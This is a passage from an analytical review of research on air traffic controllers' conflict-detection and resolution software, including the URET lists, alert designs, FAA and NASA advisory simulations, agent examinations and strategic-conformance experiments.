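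### Keeping a list in order

URET's list replaced paper flight progress strips, which controllers arranged by hand. A controller might group the strips of flights that would cross the same point and order them by time. The strips for A and B would then have been side by side, showing the same level and almost the same time, and the controller could have found the conflict without software. URET's list left out these crossing times. Controllers could find them elsewhere in the system, and the alerts did part of the same job, but a controller reading the list was less likely to find a conflict that the probe had missed.

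Corker and colleagues describe sorting the list as a dilemma. Controllers who sorted it by hand could keep the order that strips had provided, but the work increased with the traffic. URET made manual sorting harder because it didn't let controllers drag a row. To move a row in the area reserved for flights needing special attention, they had to click a small mark beside the call sign, choose the new place and click again to finish.

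Controllers who let the software sort flights by time in the sector didn't have to sort them by hand, but the rows moved without warning. After looking at the radar, they had to search the list for any flight whose row had moved. The rows were also harder to find than paper strips because they were smaller.

Sorting by call sign made each row's position predictable, but it grouped flights of the same airline. American 214 might be next to American 241, so the controller could read the wrong row or enter a clearance for the wrong flight.

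Corker and colleagues visited four American centres in 2004 and found that 52% of controllers sorted the list by call sign, 14% by time in the sector, 9% by hand and 1% by departure time. They don't account for the other 24%. They had expected call-sign sorting to dominate in medium to heavy traffic because it reduces searching, and they take the figures as confirmation. But they don't break the figures down by traffic level, so call-sign sorting may have been a habit or a local custom.

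Some evidence also suggests that controllers can manage without arranging flight data at all. Corker and colleagues review a 1993 experiment in which Vortac and colleagues glued the strips in place and took away the controllers' pencils. The controllers performed no worse, and they granted more pilots' requests, and sooner. In a 1995 experiment, Albright and colleagues removed the strips entirely. Controllers asked the computer for flight data more often, but they spent 19% more time looking at the radar and performed as well as before. Corker and colleagues caution that the conditions in such studies were fairly easy. The experiments still weaken the argument that controllers need to order the list by hand, although they don't show that automatic reordering is harmless.

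Red marked the most serious alerts, but yellow and blue stood out more against the black background because the screen produced each of them from two colours of light and red from only one. A duller red meant that the conflict would occur while an aircraft was changing height. Controllers could hardly tell the two reds apart unless both were on the screen, and the difference matters because the probe's predictions are least reliable for these aircraft. Corker and colleagues reached these conclusions by working through the controllers' training course and applying design principles, not by timing controllers or counting their mistakes.

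### Errors blamed on the list

Corker and colleagues also read the official reports on losses of separation at Memphis, Indianapolis, Cleveland and Kansas City, the first centres to use URET. The reports covered 1999 to 2002 at Memphis and Indianapolis, and 2001 to 2002 at Cleveland and Kansas City. In 2002, the four centres had 168 losses of separation, and 46 reports listed URET as a source of the error.

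Difficulty with visual search was the most common explanation in the reports that blamed URET. The study gives its share as 46% in a chart, 40% in the discussion of visual search and 48% in the analysis of the display. The chart's figure is the easiest to reconcile with the data, because the chart's six percentages correspond to whole numbers of reports that add up to 46. These are 21 reports of visual search, 11 of communication, 6 each of distraction and procedure, and 1 each of disagreement with URET and an action that went wrong. No whole number of reports out of 46 gives 40%.

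These reports are weak evidence that the list made control less safe. Losses of separation at the four centres fell slightly, from 177 in 2001 to 168 in 2002. The number blamed on URET rose from none in 2001, when only three of the centres had figures, to 46 across all four in 2002. Over the whole period, Corker and colleagues found no systematic trend linked to URET. The list may have replaced older causes of error, or investigators may have begun to name URET in cases they would earlier have described differently. The controllers' union and the FAA had also agreed on limited immunity for errors while URET was being introduced, which may have given controllers a reason to mention it.

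Corker and colleagues don't report how often visual search contributed to losses of separation that did not involve URET, or to those that occurred when controllers used paper strips. If the share was also near half in those cases, the list was no worse than the paper strips it replaced. The reports do support the narrower conclusion that when controllers or investigators blamed the tool, it was usually because information was hard to find on it. Only one report concerned a disagreement with the probe's prediction. Call-sign confusion isn't among the six causes, so the predicted danger of sorting by call sign remains unconfirmed.

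### Several tools on one screen

The planning controller's screen may have to hold other tools as well as the conflict list. For the FAA's *Collocation of User Request Evaluation Tool, Traffic Management Advisor* (2004), human factors specialists studied what would happen if URET shared a workstation with two other tools, one that scheduled arrivals and one that let controllers send text messages to pilots. Four experts with experience as controllers worked through common events, such as a request to climb or an engine failure, and imagined how they would use the tools.

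The experts expected controllers to use URET and text messages together in 10 of 39 groups of tasks. Both tools would be on the planning controller's screen, and the experts expected their windows to cover each other. The FAA evaluators also found that the tools used the same signs for different things. Blue meant a conflict with restricted airspace in URET but a "standby" reply in the messaging tool. The letter H could mean a heavy aircraft, a heading or a delayed handover message. Only one of the two controllers would see URET's conflict alerts, so the pair would have to talk more. The exercise relied on imagination rather than working systems, so it could not show how often any of these problems would cause a mistake.

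*Human Factors Issues in the Collocation of URET, TMA, and CPDLC*, by Sollenberger and Della Rocco, describes a simulation that tested some of these expectations. Twelve controllers worked in teams of two, with every combination of the three tools from none to all. Planning controllers enlarged the URET list until it filled most of the screen, because a smaller window cut off information they needed. Clicking on the list brought it to the front, where it covered the message windows. A planning controller could then miss a message the radar controller had sent, and might recommend a manoeuvre that no longer fitted the plan.

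The controllers blamed the clutter on the messaging tool. Planning controllers rated how often URET caused clutter at only 2.5 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), even when the other tools were present. But neither tool caused much clutter alone, and all the planning controllers already used URET at work and had never used the messaging tool. Sollenberger and Della Rocco think familiarity with URET explains the ratings. This is a reason to be careful with any study that asks controllers which display they prefer.

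Planning controllers also rated their work as more mentally demanding when they had more tools, although the ratings were never very high. Traffic was only moderate, so the result might have been different in a busy sector. Both groups of researchers recommended putting information from the messaging tool into the URET display. That would remove the overlapping windows but add columns or symbols to a list that Corker and colleagues already considered hard to search.

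### Alert sounds

Controllers may not be looking at the right part of the screen when a short-term conflict alert appears, so many systems add a sound. In a system used in Ireland and four other European countries, the same four beeps announced three different dangers: two aircraft too close together, an aircraft too low, and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) compared these beeps with a spoken alert of the same length. For a conflict, the spoken alert was a beep, the word "conflict" twice and another beep.

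Of the 77 qualified Irish controllers who took part, 38 heard the beeps and 39 heard the spoken alerts. The controllers each looked at three pictures of a radar screen with 18 aircraft and, when they heard the alert, marked the aircraft that had caused it.

| Danger | Mean response with beeps | Mean response with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between two aircraft | 5.18 seconds | 2.56 seconds |
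| Restricted airspace | 3.09 seconds | 2.68 seconds |
| Low altitude | 3.71 seconds | 2.78 seconds |

The spoken alert halved the response time for conflicts but made less difference for the other dangers. Kearney and colleagues suggest that this is because the screen already displayed a written label for low altitude and restricted airspace but not for a conflict. In a conflict, the controller also had to find two aircraft instead of one. If the missing label explains the difference, adding one might bring some of the same benefit without changing the sound. The controllers' experience made no significant difference.

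The experiment measured how quickly controllers identified the aircraft, not how quickly or how well they resolved the conflict. The alert comes about 90 seconds before the danger, so a saving of 2.6 seconds is about 3% of the warning time. The saving could matter more if the controller would otherwise mistake one danger for another, but Kearney and colleagues timed each response until the controller gave the correct answer and did not report a separate error rate. They also conclude that speech improved the controllers' awareness of the situation, but they inferred this from the response times and did not measure it.

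Controllers in the experiment knew that an alert was coming and had nothing else to do. At work, they may be listening to a pilot when an alert sounds, and a spoken word could be harder to separate from the pilot's voice than a beep would be. A voice that repeats "conflict" for every false alert might also become more irritating than a beep, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

### Showing uncertainty and free paths

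Most conflict displays show only whether a conflict is predicted. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* (Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy) describes a 2025 design from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that shows how likely each conflict is. The software simulates the flights many times with different winds, speeds and pilot reaction times, and counts how often the protected zones around the aircraft overlap. It colours areas on the map red if the probability of conflict is above 90%, orange from 40% to 90%, and green below 40%.

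The colour depends heavily on how much error the designer assumes. Suppose only B's speed is uncertain and the error follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2%, the chance that A and B lose separation is about 91%, which is red. With 3%, it is about 81%, which is orange. A controller could easily attribute the difference in colour to the traffic rather than to the software's assumption.

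Green is also a risky choice for the lowest band. On the British graph, green means no action is needed, but on the German map it could mean a 39% chance of a conflict. A controller used to one display could misread the other.

Ten people, eight air traffic scientists and two students, rated the German design on a scale from 1 to 10. Two of the ten held controller qualifications. On average, they gave the general concept 8.2 and the maps 8.9. Half gave the separate view of height against time 8 or more, and half gave it 6 or less. That view merges all the risk levels into a single red bar, so it loses the information that distinguishes the design. The conflict areas also took more than 10 seconds to update, which participants saw as a serious obstacle to making decisions quickly. Nöhren and colleagues did not measure whether the display helped anyone detect or resolve conflicts, and the ratings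 are weak evidence of what working controllers would think.

Solution-space displays show controllers which actions are available and leave the choice to them. In 2024 the Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over parts of north-west Europe, introduced a display that works on the same principle as the heading-and-speed diagram for A and B. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, describe two related designs. One marks the stretches of an aircraft's path where a conflict would occur. The other shades the places on the map where the controller could add one turning point without causing a conflict or too much delay. According to Zou and colleagues, studies have found that such displays support controllers well but don't necessarily make traffic more efficient, and that controllers using them often miss the best solution.

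Zou and colleagues therefore use the solution space to calculate a complete path, which may have several turns. From the aircraft's present position, the software works out which points on a grid the aircraft can reach directly without a conflict or too sharp a turn. It selects the most promising point, repeats the calculation from there, and continues until the path reaches the sector exit. In tests on a Dutch sector with points 2.5 miles apart, the fastest version found a path in 3.2 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a controller could move a proposed route around on the screen and see the result immediately. A slower version searches more possibilities and finds a path more often, but takes about 27 times as long.

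In principle, a controller can inspect every step of this search and see which constraint ruled out a path. Zou and colleagues distinguish this from understanding the result, which they did not test. Their work removes one practical obstacle, the delay that troubled users of the German display, but it doesn't show that controllers would find better solutions using this search.

### Comparing the formats

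None of these studies gave controllers the same conflicts in a list and on a graph, so they don't show which format is better. The 2016 FAA simulation by Willems and colleagues comes closer, because it compared a probe with and without alerts on the radar display. The results differ by measure.

Controllers were faster with the radar display and preferred it, but observers rated their awareness lower. They may have been faster partly because they waited for the probe to flag problems, which would be a disadvantage whenever it missed one.

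Researchers have studied accuracy less than speed or preference. A fair test would have to include conflicts that the software fails to show and count how many of them controllers find with each display. Without such conflicts, the display that draws the most attention to its alerts is likely to look best, even if it leads controllers to stop looking for conflicts on their own.

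## Simulations in which software proposes or carries out the resolution

Unlike the displays described so far, some software chooses a manoeuvre itself and either recommends it to the controller or sends it directly to the aircraft. In simulations, participants' use of such advice has depended more on how busy they were and how much effort it saved them than on how good they thought it was.

### One resolution for each alert

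The FAA's Conflict Resolution Advisory, a prototype of the early 1990s, tried to calculate a single manoeuvre for each short-term conflict alert and displayed it in the text list of alerts. "R30" beside a call sign, for instance, meant a right turn of 30 degrees. The software had no data on storms or restricted airspace, so the controller had to check the manoeuvre before passing it to the pilot. The designers needed to know how long this would take, because a manoeuvre that works immediately may not work half a minute later.

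In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype*, Cardosi, Warner and colleagues (1992) measured the delay in a 1991 simulation with six qualified controllers from the Fort Worth centre. Each worked alone in a simulated familiar sector, with moderately heavy to very heavy traffic. In the first week, three of them could use the advice or ignore it. They usually resolved the conflict themselves and read the message afterwards if they had time. They issued the suggested manoeuvre only 16 times, and said they had occasionally done so just to see what it would do.

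This gave too few responses to analyse, so Cardosi and colleagues changed the instructions for the other three controllers in the second week. These controllers had to read each message aloud and say whether the manoeuvre was acceptable, but they did not have to use the manoeuvre. Over 358 alerts, they judged 90 manoeuvres acceptable and 35 unacceptable. Of the other 233 alerts, 90 were nuisance alerts, 45 involved aircraft the controller was not talking to, 38 came without a manoeuvre, and 60 received no comment.

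*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992) repeated the exercise with improved software, eight controllers and 1,411 alerts. Both studies timed noticing, reading and deciding as a single interval, which ended when the controller began to say the manoeuvre was acceptable. For the remaining step, acting, they used recordings of 80 real radio calls in which controllers told pilots to manoeuvre to avoid other traffic.

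| Step | 1991, mean | 1991, slow case | 1992, mean | 1992, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, read and decide | 12.7 s | 26 s | 17.7 s | 30 s |
| Tell the pilot and hear a correct reply | 10.9 s | 22.5 s | 10.9 s | 22.5 s |
| Total | 23.6 s | 40 s | 28.6 s | 49 s |

The slow case is the time that only one response in twenty exceeds. The slow totals are smaller than the sums of their parts because a slow controller is seldom paired with a slow pilot.

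If an alert comes two minutes before a loss of separation, the average delay uses up a fifth to a quarter of the warning time, and the slow case uses up a third or more. In the earlier example, aircraft A could stay 5 miles from B by turning 11 degrees right two minutes before their closest approach. After a delay of 40 seconds it would have to turn 17 degrees, and after 49 seconds 19 degrees, even if it could turn instantly. Software that ignored the delay would therefore recommend too small a turn. In the 1992 test, controllers who rejected a manoeuvre usually did so because they thought a turn was too small or would cause a conflict with another aircraft.

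After the first test, the engineers raised the delay that the software assumed from 24 to 40 seconds, which left fewer manoeuvres that would still work. In 1992 the software offered a manoeuvre for only 43% of the alerts, partly for this reason and partly because more of the aircraft were outside the controllers' authority. Cardosi and colleagues think this low rate made controllers less inclined to look at the list, which would have slowed their responses further. Each controller also faced about 20 alerts an hour, twice as many as in 1991.

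The controllers responded faster in 1991 but made more mistakes. They misreported 24 messages. They got the call sign wrong eight times without noticing, and one read a right turn of 40 degrees as a left turn of 30. In 1992 there were five such errors.

The 1991 test also shows that controllers can find advice acceptable far more often than they follow it. In the second week, a quarter of all alerts came with a manoeuvre that the controller judged acceptable. The first week had about 300 alerts by the later study's count, so about 75 would have offered acceptable advice if the proportion was the same. Controllers followed the advice 16 times that week, about a fifth of that estimate. The comparison is rough because different people took part each week, but the controllers in 1992 gave a similar impression. They judged three-quarters of the manoeuvres they assessed to be acceptable, yet six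 of the eight said controllers would not use the system as it stood because it was too unreliable.

Some of the controllers' objections would apply even to reliable advice. One controller said they would never look away from two converging aircraft to read a list. Others said that checking a message in a crisis takes time better spent thinking of a solution, and that a suggestion different from their own might make them doubt a good plan. They also worried that regular use would leave them less able to solve conflicts if the system failed.

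### Two and three times the traffic

NASA began its research expecting American air traffic to triple by about 2025. The number of conflicts grows roughly with the square of the traffic, because the number of pairs of aircraft does. Under a NASA proposal called the Advanced Airspace Concept, software on the ground would eventually resolve conflicts without a controller and send each new route by data link, as a digital message that the aircraft's navigation computer can load.

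*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) reports the first test of this software with people. The software selects one of the two conflicting aircraft and ranks possible manoeuvres for it. It turns the first manoeuvre into a detailed path, checks that the aircraft can fly it and that it causes no new conflict, and moves to the next if either check fails. In this test, it tried sideways detours first, then climbs, then descents.

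The nine participants were four retired controllers, four pilots who had recently graduated in aviation, and a student preparing to enter controller training. They handled about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft in two combined sectors, with roughly 8, 32 or 70 conflicts in half an hour. In the manual runs, the computer flagged every conflict and the participants used trial plans to build their own resolutions. In the interactive runs, they could also request a resolution from the software and accept, change or reject it. In the automatic runs, the software worked alone.

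| Traffic | Losses of separation per run: manual | Interactive | Automatic | Mean workload (1 to 7): manual | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Double | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Triple | 28.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

At triple traffic, the software cut losses of separation by 85% and reduced workload from high to moderate. The manual figures may understate the difficulty because they leave out a retired controller who gave up during both manual runs at that level.

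Participants relied on the software more as traffic grew. They used it for 73% of their resolutions at current traffic, 86% at double and 96% at triple, and the share of its proposals that they changed or rejected fell from 9% to 7% and then 3%. But their ratings of how acceptable the proposals were also fell, from 6.6 out of 7 to 5.7. Homola suggests that participants came to use the software to save time and accepted its proposals out of necessity.

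The pace of the work supports this explanation. At triple traffic, participants attempted 109 resolutions in 30 minutes, or one every 16 seconds. Controllers in the FAA tests took about that long to notice, read and assess one proposal. NASA's software drew its proposals on the radar picture, which is probably quicker to check than a line of text, but participants still had little time to think of an alternative. A low rejection rate in heavy traffic is therefore weak evidence that people agree with the advice.

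The software also failed to make up for the extra traffic. Participants had one loss of separation in 16 runs with current traffic and no proposals, but about nine in 16 with double traffic and the software's help. The automatic runs were also not safe at the higher traffic levels, although the software received flawless warning of every conflict. Homola points out that the full concept includes another system for conflicts only a few minutes away, which this test left out.

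The workload ratings are low partly because the participants, unlike real controllers, did not talk to pilots, hand over aircraft or look for conflicts. In an earlier NASA study that included many of these tasks, controllers rated their workload at nearly 4 out of 7 with current traffic, compared with about 1 here. Fewer than half of Homola's participants had ever worked as controllers, so the high acceptance rate may also reflect a lack of confidence in their own solutions.

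### Optional advice in a fuller job

In August 2012 NASA ran a more realistic simulation of five sectors near Cleveland. Five FAA front-line managers worked as radar controllers and two as supervisors; one of the seven had recently retired. Over four stages, traffic rose from its then-current level to double that, and the software took on more of the work.

Homola, Morey and colleagues examined the third stage in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*. Traffic was 50% above the current level. Half the aircraft could receive new routes by data link, and controllers had to instruct the rest by voice. Controllers could ask the software for a resolution but didn't have to.

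Controllers asked the software for a resolution in 22% of the 1,073 cases in which their screens showed a conflict. They rejected 54% of the 258 proposals that followed, compared with 3% to 9% in the 2008 study. These controllers were more experienced, and although they had more other work to do, traffic was lighter than at Homola's two higher levels. They therefore had the skill, and perhaps the time, to find their own solutions.

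Controllers rejected many proposals because of the work they would create. They rejected 74% of proposals for aircraft they had to instruct by voice, compared with 47% for aircraft with data link. They rejected 75% when another controller was responsible for the aircraft, which required coordinating the change, compared with 51% for their own aircraft. They were also more likely to reject a proposal if the loss of separation would occur in someone else's sector. These comparisons don't separate the factors, but they suggest that controllers may reject a sound proposal because it is troublesome to carry out.

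After rejecting a proposal, controllers most often asked for a resolution that moved the other aircraft. They also often changed the type of manoeuvre, for example from a detour to a new level. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes used the software to explore the traffic, much as they would use a trial plan. This would explain why they kept using the software at the same rate throughout and rated their confidence in it at 5.5 out of 7, even though they rejected more than half of its proposals.

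Use of the software also depended on individual habits. The controller of one sector used it for 34% of conflicts and the controller of another for only 6%, although the second sector had far more conflicts. Only five radar controllers took part, so the average rates depend heavily on who they were.

### Controllers as supervisors

In the fourth stage, traffic was double the current level and every aircraft had data link. The software detected conflicts, sent resolutions to the aircraft and handed flights over to the next sector. The controllers supervised it and dealt with any problem it referred to them. They could also stop it from acting on a particular aircraft and handle that aircraft themselves.

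Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, found that controllers often acted soon after a conflict appeared, without waiting for the software to refer it to them. The software's settings prevented it from acting until eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation. An intervention in this simulation therefore does not necessarily mean that the software had failed, because it may not yet have been allowed to act. Early interventions also reduce the workload that controllers should save by supervising the software, since it would probably have resolved many of these conflicts a minute or two later.

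Controllers and the software also resolved conflicts differently. The software changed routes whenever it could, while controllers still used altitude changes for roughly a quarter or more of the conflicts they handled that involved at least one aircraft in level flight. In the first stage, when controllers gave all instructions by voice, altitude changes had made up 83% of resolutions. Mercer and colleagues think data link explains much of the shift toward route changes, because a new route takes a long time to read out over the radio. If the data link failed, controllers would have to return to voice in double the traffic, and the route changes they usually used would be slow to give.

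Mercer and colleagues compare how people and software resolved conflicts, but not how many losses of separation occurred in each stage, so their analysis can't establish whether supervision was safer than the interactive runs of 2008. It does show that formally dividing the work doesn't ensure that controllers will follow the division.

### When the software has no answer

Results from routine conditions reveal little about emergencies or software failures. The FAA's scenarios included emergencies, storms and aircraft without radio, but neither FAA report gives separate results for these events. Homola told participants to trust the conflict detection completely and left recovery from failures to later research.

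In the third stage of the 2012 simulation, the software found no resolution for 72 of 354 requests, about one in five. Controllers had tried the software in only two of the 15 losses of separation in that stage. In one, the conflict alert came less than a minute before the loss of separation, too late for software designed to work at least three minutes ahead. In the other, a departing aircraft climbed into the path of a second aircraft. A controller in an adjacent sector asked for a resolution three times and received none, and the controller responsible for the airspace never asked.

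Homola and colleagues conclude that the software did not cause either loss. Still, the three failed requests may have taken up time that the first controller could have better used to call the second. In the other 13 cases, nobody consulted the software, so it could not have helped.

More automation lowers routine workload, but it may leave the controller less able to step in. The FAA's controllers feared losing their skills, and Bowden and colleagues found that people who relied on automatic conflict highlighting often missed the one conflict it failed to show. Training and better displays might reduce these effects.

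They would not help if there is too much traffic for a person to handle. Homola's manual runs at triple traffic give a rough idea of what would happen if the resolution software failed. Participants had 28 losses of separation per run, even though they were already working every conflict themselves and still had perfect conflict detection. A controller who had been supervising until the failure would probably do worse, at least until the centre could stop more aircraft from entering.

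A centre could avoid this danger by accepting only as much traffic as its controllers can handle unaided. EUROCONTROL already requires centres to ignore the short-term conflict alert when they calculate capacity. But that limit would prevent the resolution software from increasing capacity, which was NASA's main reason for developing it. NASA's alternative was a second program that turned aircraft apart when less than three minutes remained before a conflict. In the fourth stage this backup acted without the controller, but it depended on the same data link as the main software.

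### An examination for software agents

Software that controls a sector alone must do more than resolve one conflict at a time. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing agents to do this. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assessed two of these agents with a version of the simulator tests that NATS gives trainees on its five-month basic course.

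The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from training material and interviews with experts. The second, Falcon, plans a path for every aircraft and repeatedly adjusts the paths to find a safe and efficient combination. Neither is a neural network trained on examples, so their results are a poor guide to how a learning system would perform.

Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises set in a fictional sector. The exercises came from the final examination, which NATS keeps separate from the practice exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded four areas of competence and wrote a report. A certified assessor then used the three reports to give a final grade in each area. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

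Neither agent passed. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any of the four areas. Hawk's developers then acted on the assessor's comments, for instance by making it identify conflicts and move aircraft into position earlier. When Hawk was examined again in August, it was satisfactory in everything except safety, and every aircraft left the sector at the agreed level.

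NATS teaches trainees to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. This standard helps explain why the safety grades may seem harsh, given that the assessors' comments on both agents record that no aircraft lost separation. Suppose an agent leaves A and B on their crossing paths at the same level and plans to turn A eight minutes from now. They never come within 5 miles of each other if everything works, but they pass 2.8 miles apart if the radio fails after seven minutes. Moving B to a different level now would ensure separation. The assessor's comments on Hawk listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. None of these seven would be included in a count of losses of separation, the main safety measure in NASA's studies.

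To check the grading, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is well above chance, but one instructor could still be noticeably stricter than another. Instructors agreed about the agents as well as they did about the trainees.

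The examination was also easier than a trainee's in some respects. The agents sent instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots, and Carvell and colleagues fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. Even a pass would have shown only that an agent had mastered part of a basic course, which trainees take well before they qualify to control real traffic.

### Competent software and willing controllers

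The instructors in these tests judged whether an agent controlled traffic well. They did not have to decide, while responsible for the aircraft, whether to issue a clearance it recommended. Even if an agent passed every part of the examination, controllers might not use it. In the FAA's earlier tests, controllers approved of most of the advice they assessed but rarely used it when they had a choice. In NASA's 2012 simulation, they expressed confidence in the software but rejected more than half of its proposals.

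Conversely, very busy controllers might accept clearances from an agent that had failed the safety grade. Participants in the 2008 study accepted 97% of proposals unchanged when they were busiest, although they rated the proposals lower than before. An expert assessment would matter more in these conditions, because controllers would have little time to make their own.

Controllers' willingness to accept advice may also depend on whether it resembles what they would have done. Instructors gave Hawk higher marks than Falcon for controlling in the first round because Hawk's rules produced techniques they recognised. Falcon tended to seek the most efficient paths at the expense of orderly, repeatable ones. But the instructors were recognising techniques from the school syllabus, which is different from finding that an agent's choice matches their own.

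*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent whose design addresses both safety and trust. Mallard works in airspace with fixed parallel lanes, so it chooses among lanes, levels and speeds instead of every possible heading. Before it issues a clearance, it simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes of radio failure. If the simulation predicts a loss of separation, Mallard tries another strategy from a list that experts helped to compile. It records the reason for each clearance for controllers to inspect.

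In early tests, the software agent Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified traffic, and in preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers, its behaviour matched expert reasoning. A walkthrough gives controllers time to follow the agent's reasons, whereas participants in Homola's study attempted a resolution about every 16 seconds at triple traffic.

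## Simulations of advice that matches the controller's own strategy

Controllers in the FAA and NASA simulations rejected a lot of advice that would have worked, partly because it was slow to check or troublesome to carry out. They may also have rejected it because they would have solved the conflict differently. In the example of aircraft A and B, turning either one 2 degrees to the right at the start would widen the gap from 2.8 miles to 5.7. A controller who always turns the aircraft that will pass behind, in this case A, might distrust software that turns B instead.

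### The case for imitation

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this idea in MUFASA, a research project within Europe's SESAR programme. They call the match between the software's solution and the controller's own "strategic conformance". Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), extends the term to the apparent reasoning behind a solution, because a controller sees only what the software suggests and has to guess why.

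Software usually searches for the best solution by a fixed measure, such as the shortest detour, while controllers tend to use rules of thumb and settle for a solution that is good enough. Their solutions will therefore often differ even when neither is wrong. A controller who sees only an instruction to turn an aircraft can't tell whether the software has found a better solution or made a mistake.

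An earlier EUROCONTROL tool, CORA, was intended to close this gap by imitating controllers as a group. Its designers collected the strategies of many controllers, and the tool offered a ranked list of solutions that should suit most of them. According to Westin, experienced controllers who tried it were broadly favourable, but they sometimes doubted that a suggestion would work, and they spent a long time searching the list for the solution they preferred. Preferences also varied by location, with controllers from Lisbon favouring turns and those from Malmö favouring changes of level.

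Testing the hypothesis with real resolution software is hard because the software's advice may differ from the controller's plan in quality as well as style, and either difference could lead the controller to reject it. The MUFASA researchers therefore used no resolution software. They recorded how controllers solved conflicts and later presented the recordings as a computer's advice.

### Sixteen controllers and their own solutions

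The participants came from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve were en-route controllers, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one was a tower controller. They had 2.5 years' experience on average. The experiment took four weeks.

1. In the first week, each controller solved 16 two-minute traffic problems by hand. There were really only four problems, each with one planned conflict. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so that controllers would not notice the repetition.
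2. In the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice. Half of each controller's advice repeated that controller's own solution to the same problem. The other half came from a colleague who had moved a different aircraft, or had used a different type or direction of manoeuvre.
3. In the last week, the same controllers worked through the problems again with the supposed computer's help. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and could solve the conflict themselves if they rejected it.

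The researchers told the controllers that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own. The simulated traffic was much simpler than real traffic. All the aircraft flew at one level, there was no wind, and controllers could change only headings and speeds. The controllers also had a solution-space diagram showing which headings would lead to a conflict.

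| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Heavier traffic | Lighter traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Mean response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

Controllers accepted their own solutions significantly more often, agreed with them more and responded to them a second sooner. In an early report of the experiment, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) concluded that strategic conformance was "a potentially important construct".

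Controllers accepted more advice in heavier traffic, and the amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whether the advice matched their own solution. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. This would agree with Homola's finding that people accepted nearly all of the software's proposals when they were busiest. However, the heavier and lighter problems contained different planned conflicts, which may account for some of the effect. Heavier traffic did not consistently make the match more or less important. The difference in agreement between own and colleagues' solutions was smaller in heavier traffic, at 0.33 standard deviations compared with 0.61 in lighter traffic, but this contrast was not statistically significant. The differences in acceptance and response time were slightly larger in heavier traffic.

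The conflicts may also have exaggerated the effect of matching. Westin acknowledges that their geometry made some solutions arguably better than others. If most controllers chose the better solution, most of the matching advice was good and most of the colleagues' advice was worse. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict by method X and four by method Y, and that all 16 would accept X 80% of the time and Y 50%, whichever method they had used themselves. They would then accept 72.5% of the matching advice and 57.5% of the rest. These invented figures are close to the real ones, even though no controller in the example favors a method because it is his or her own.

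### Why did controllers reject themselves?

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that repeated their own solutions. If they had wanted only for the advice to match their own solutions, and their preferred solutions had not changed, they would have rejected none.

Controllers may have rejected their own recorded solutions because they had changed their minds. Suppose a controller would now choose the recorded solution again in 80% of cases, and accepts 56.6% of the other recordings, the same rate as for a colleague's solutions. For an overall acceptance rate of 75%, the controller must accept about 80% of the recordings that still match and reject about 20% of them for some other reason. If the 56.6% rate holds, changes of mind could explain all the rejections only if no more than about 42% of the recordings still matched what the controller wanted.

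Controllers took 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's solution and 6.0 seconds to reject their own. Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's solution quickly because it was so unlike their own. Westin suggests that some of the recorded solutions poorly matched how the controller normally worked, and that the controller may have remembered them as mistakes.

In the 2015 paper *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations: controllers solve the same conflict differently over time, they are biased against advice from a machine, or they had not understood the advice. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, five of them experienced and nine in training. The planned conflict resembled the one between A and B, with two aircraft crossing at right angles at the same speed. The researchers chose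 it because no solution was obviously better, which should also reduce the problem with the Irish conflicts.

**Inconsistency.** Each controller solved the conflict by hand four times. How consistent they were depended on what the researchers compared.

| What stayed the same | Consistent controllers, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Which aircraft the controller moved, when moving only one | 6 |
| The direction of the turn, whichever aircraft turned | 8 |
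| Which aircraft turned, and that it turned right | 3 |
| Which aircraft passed behind the other | 8 |
| Whether the aircraft the controller moved first went behind or in front | 11 |

The last row is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because only an even split between behind and in front counted as inconsistent. Someone who chose by coin toss would avoid an even split five times in eight, so about nine of the 14 would have counted as consistent by chance. Stronger evidence is that ten of the controllers did the same thing all four times on at least one of the researchers' measures.

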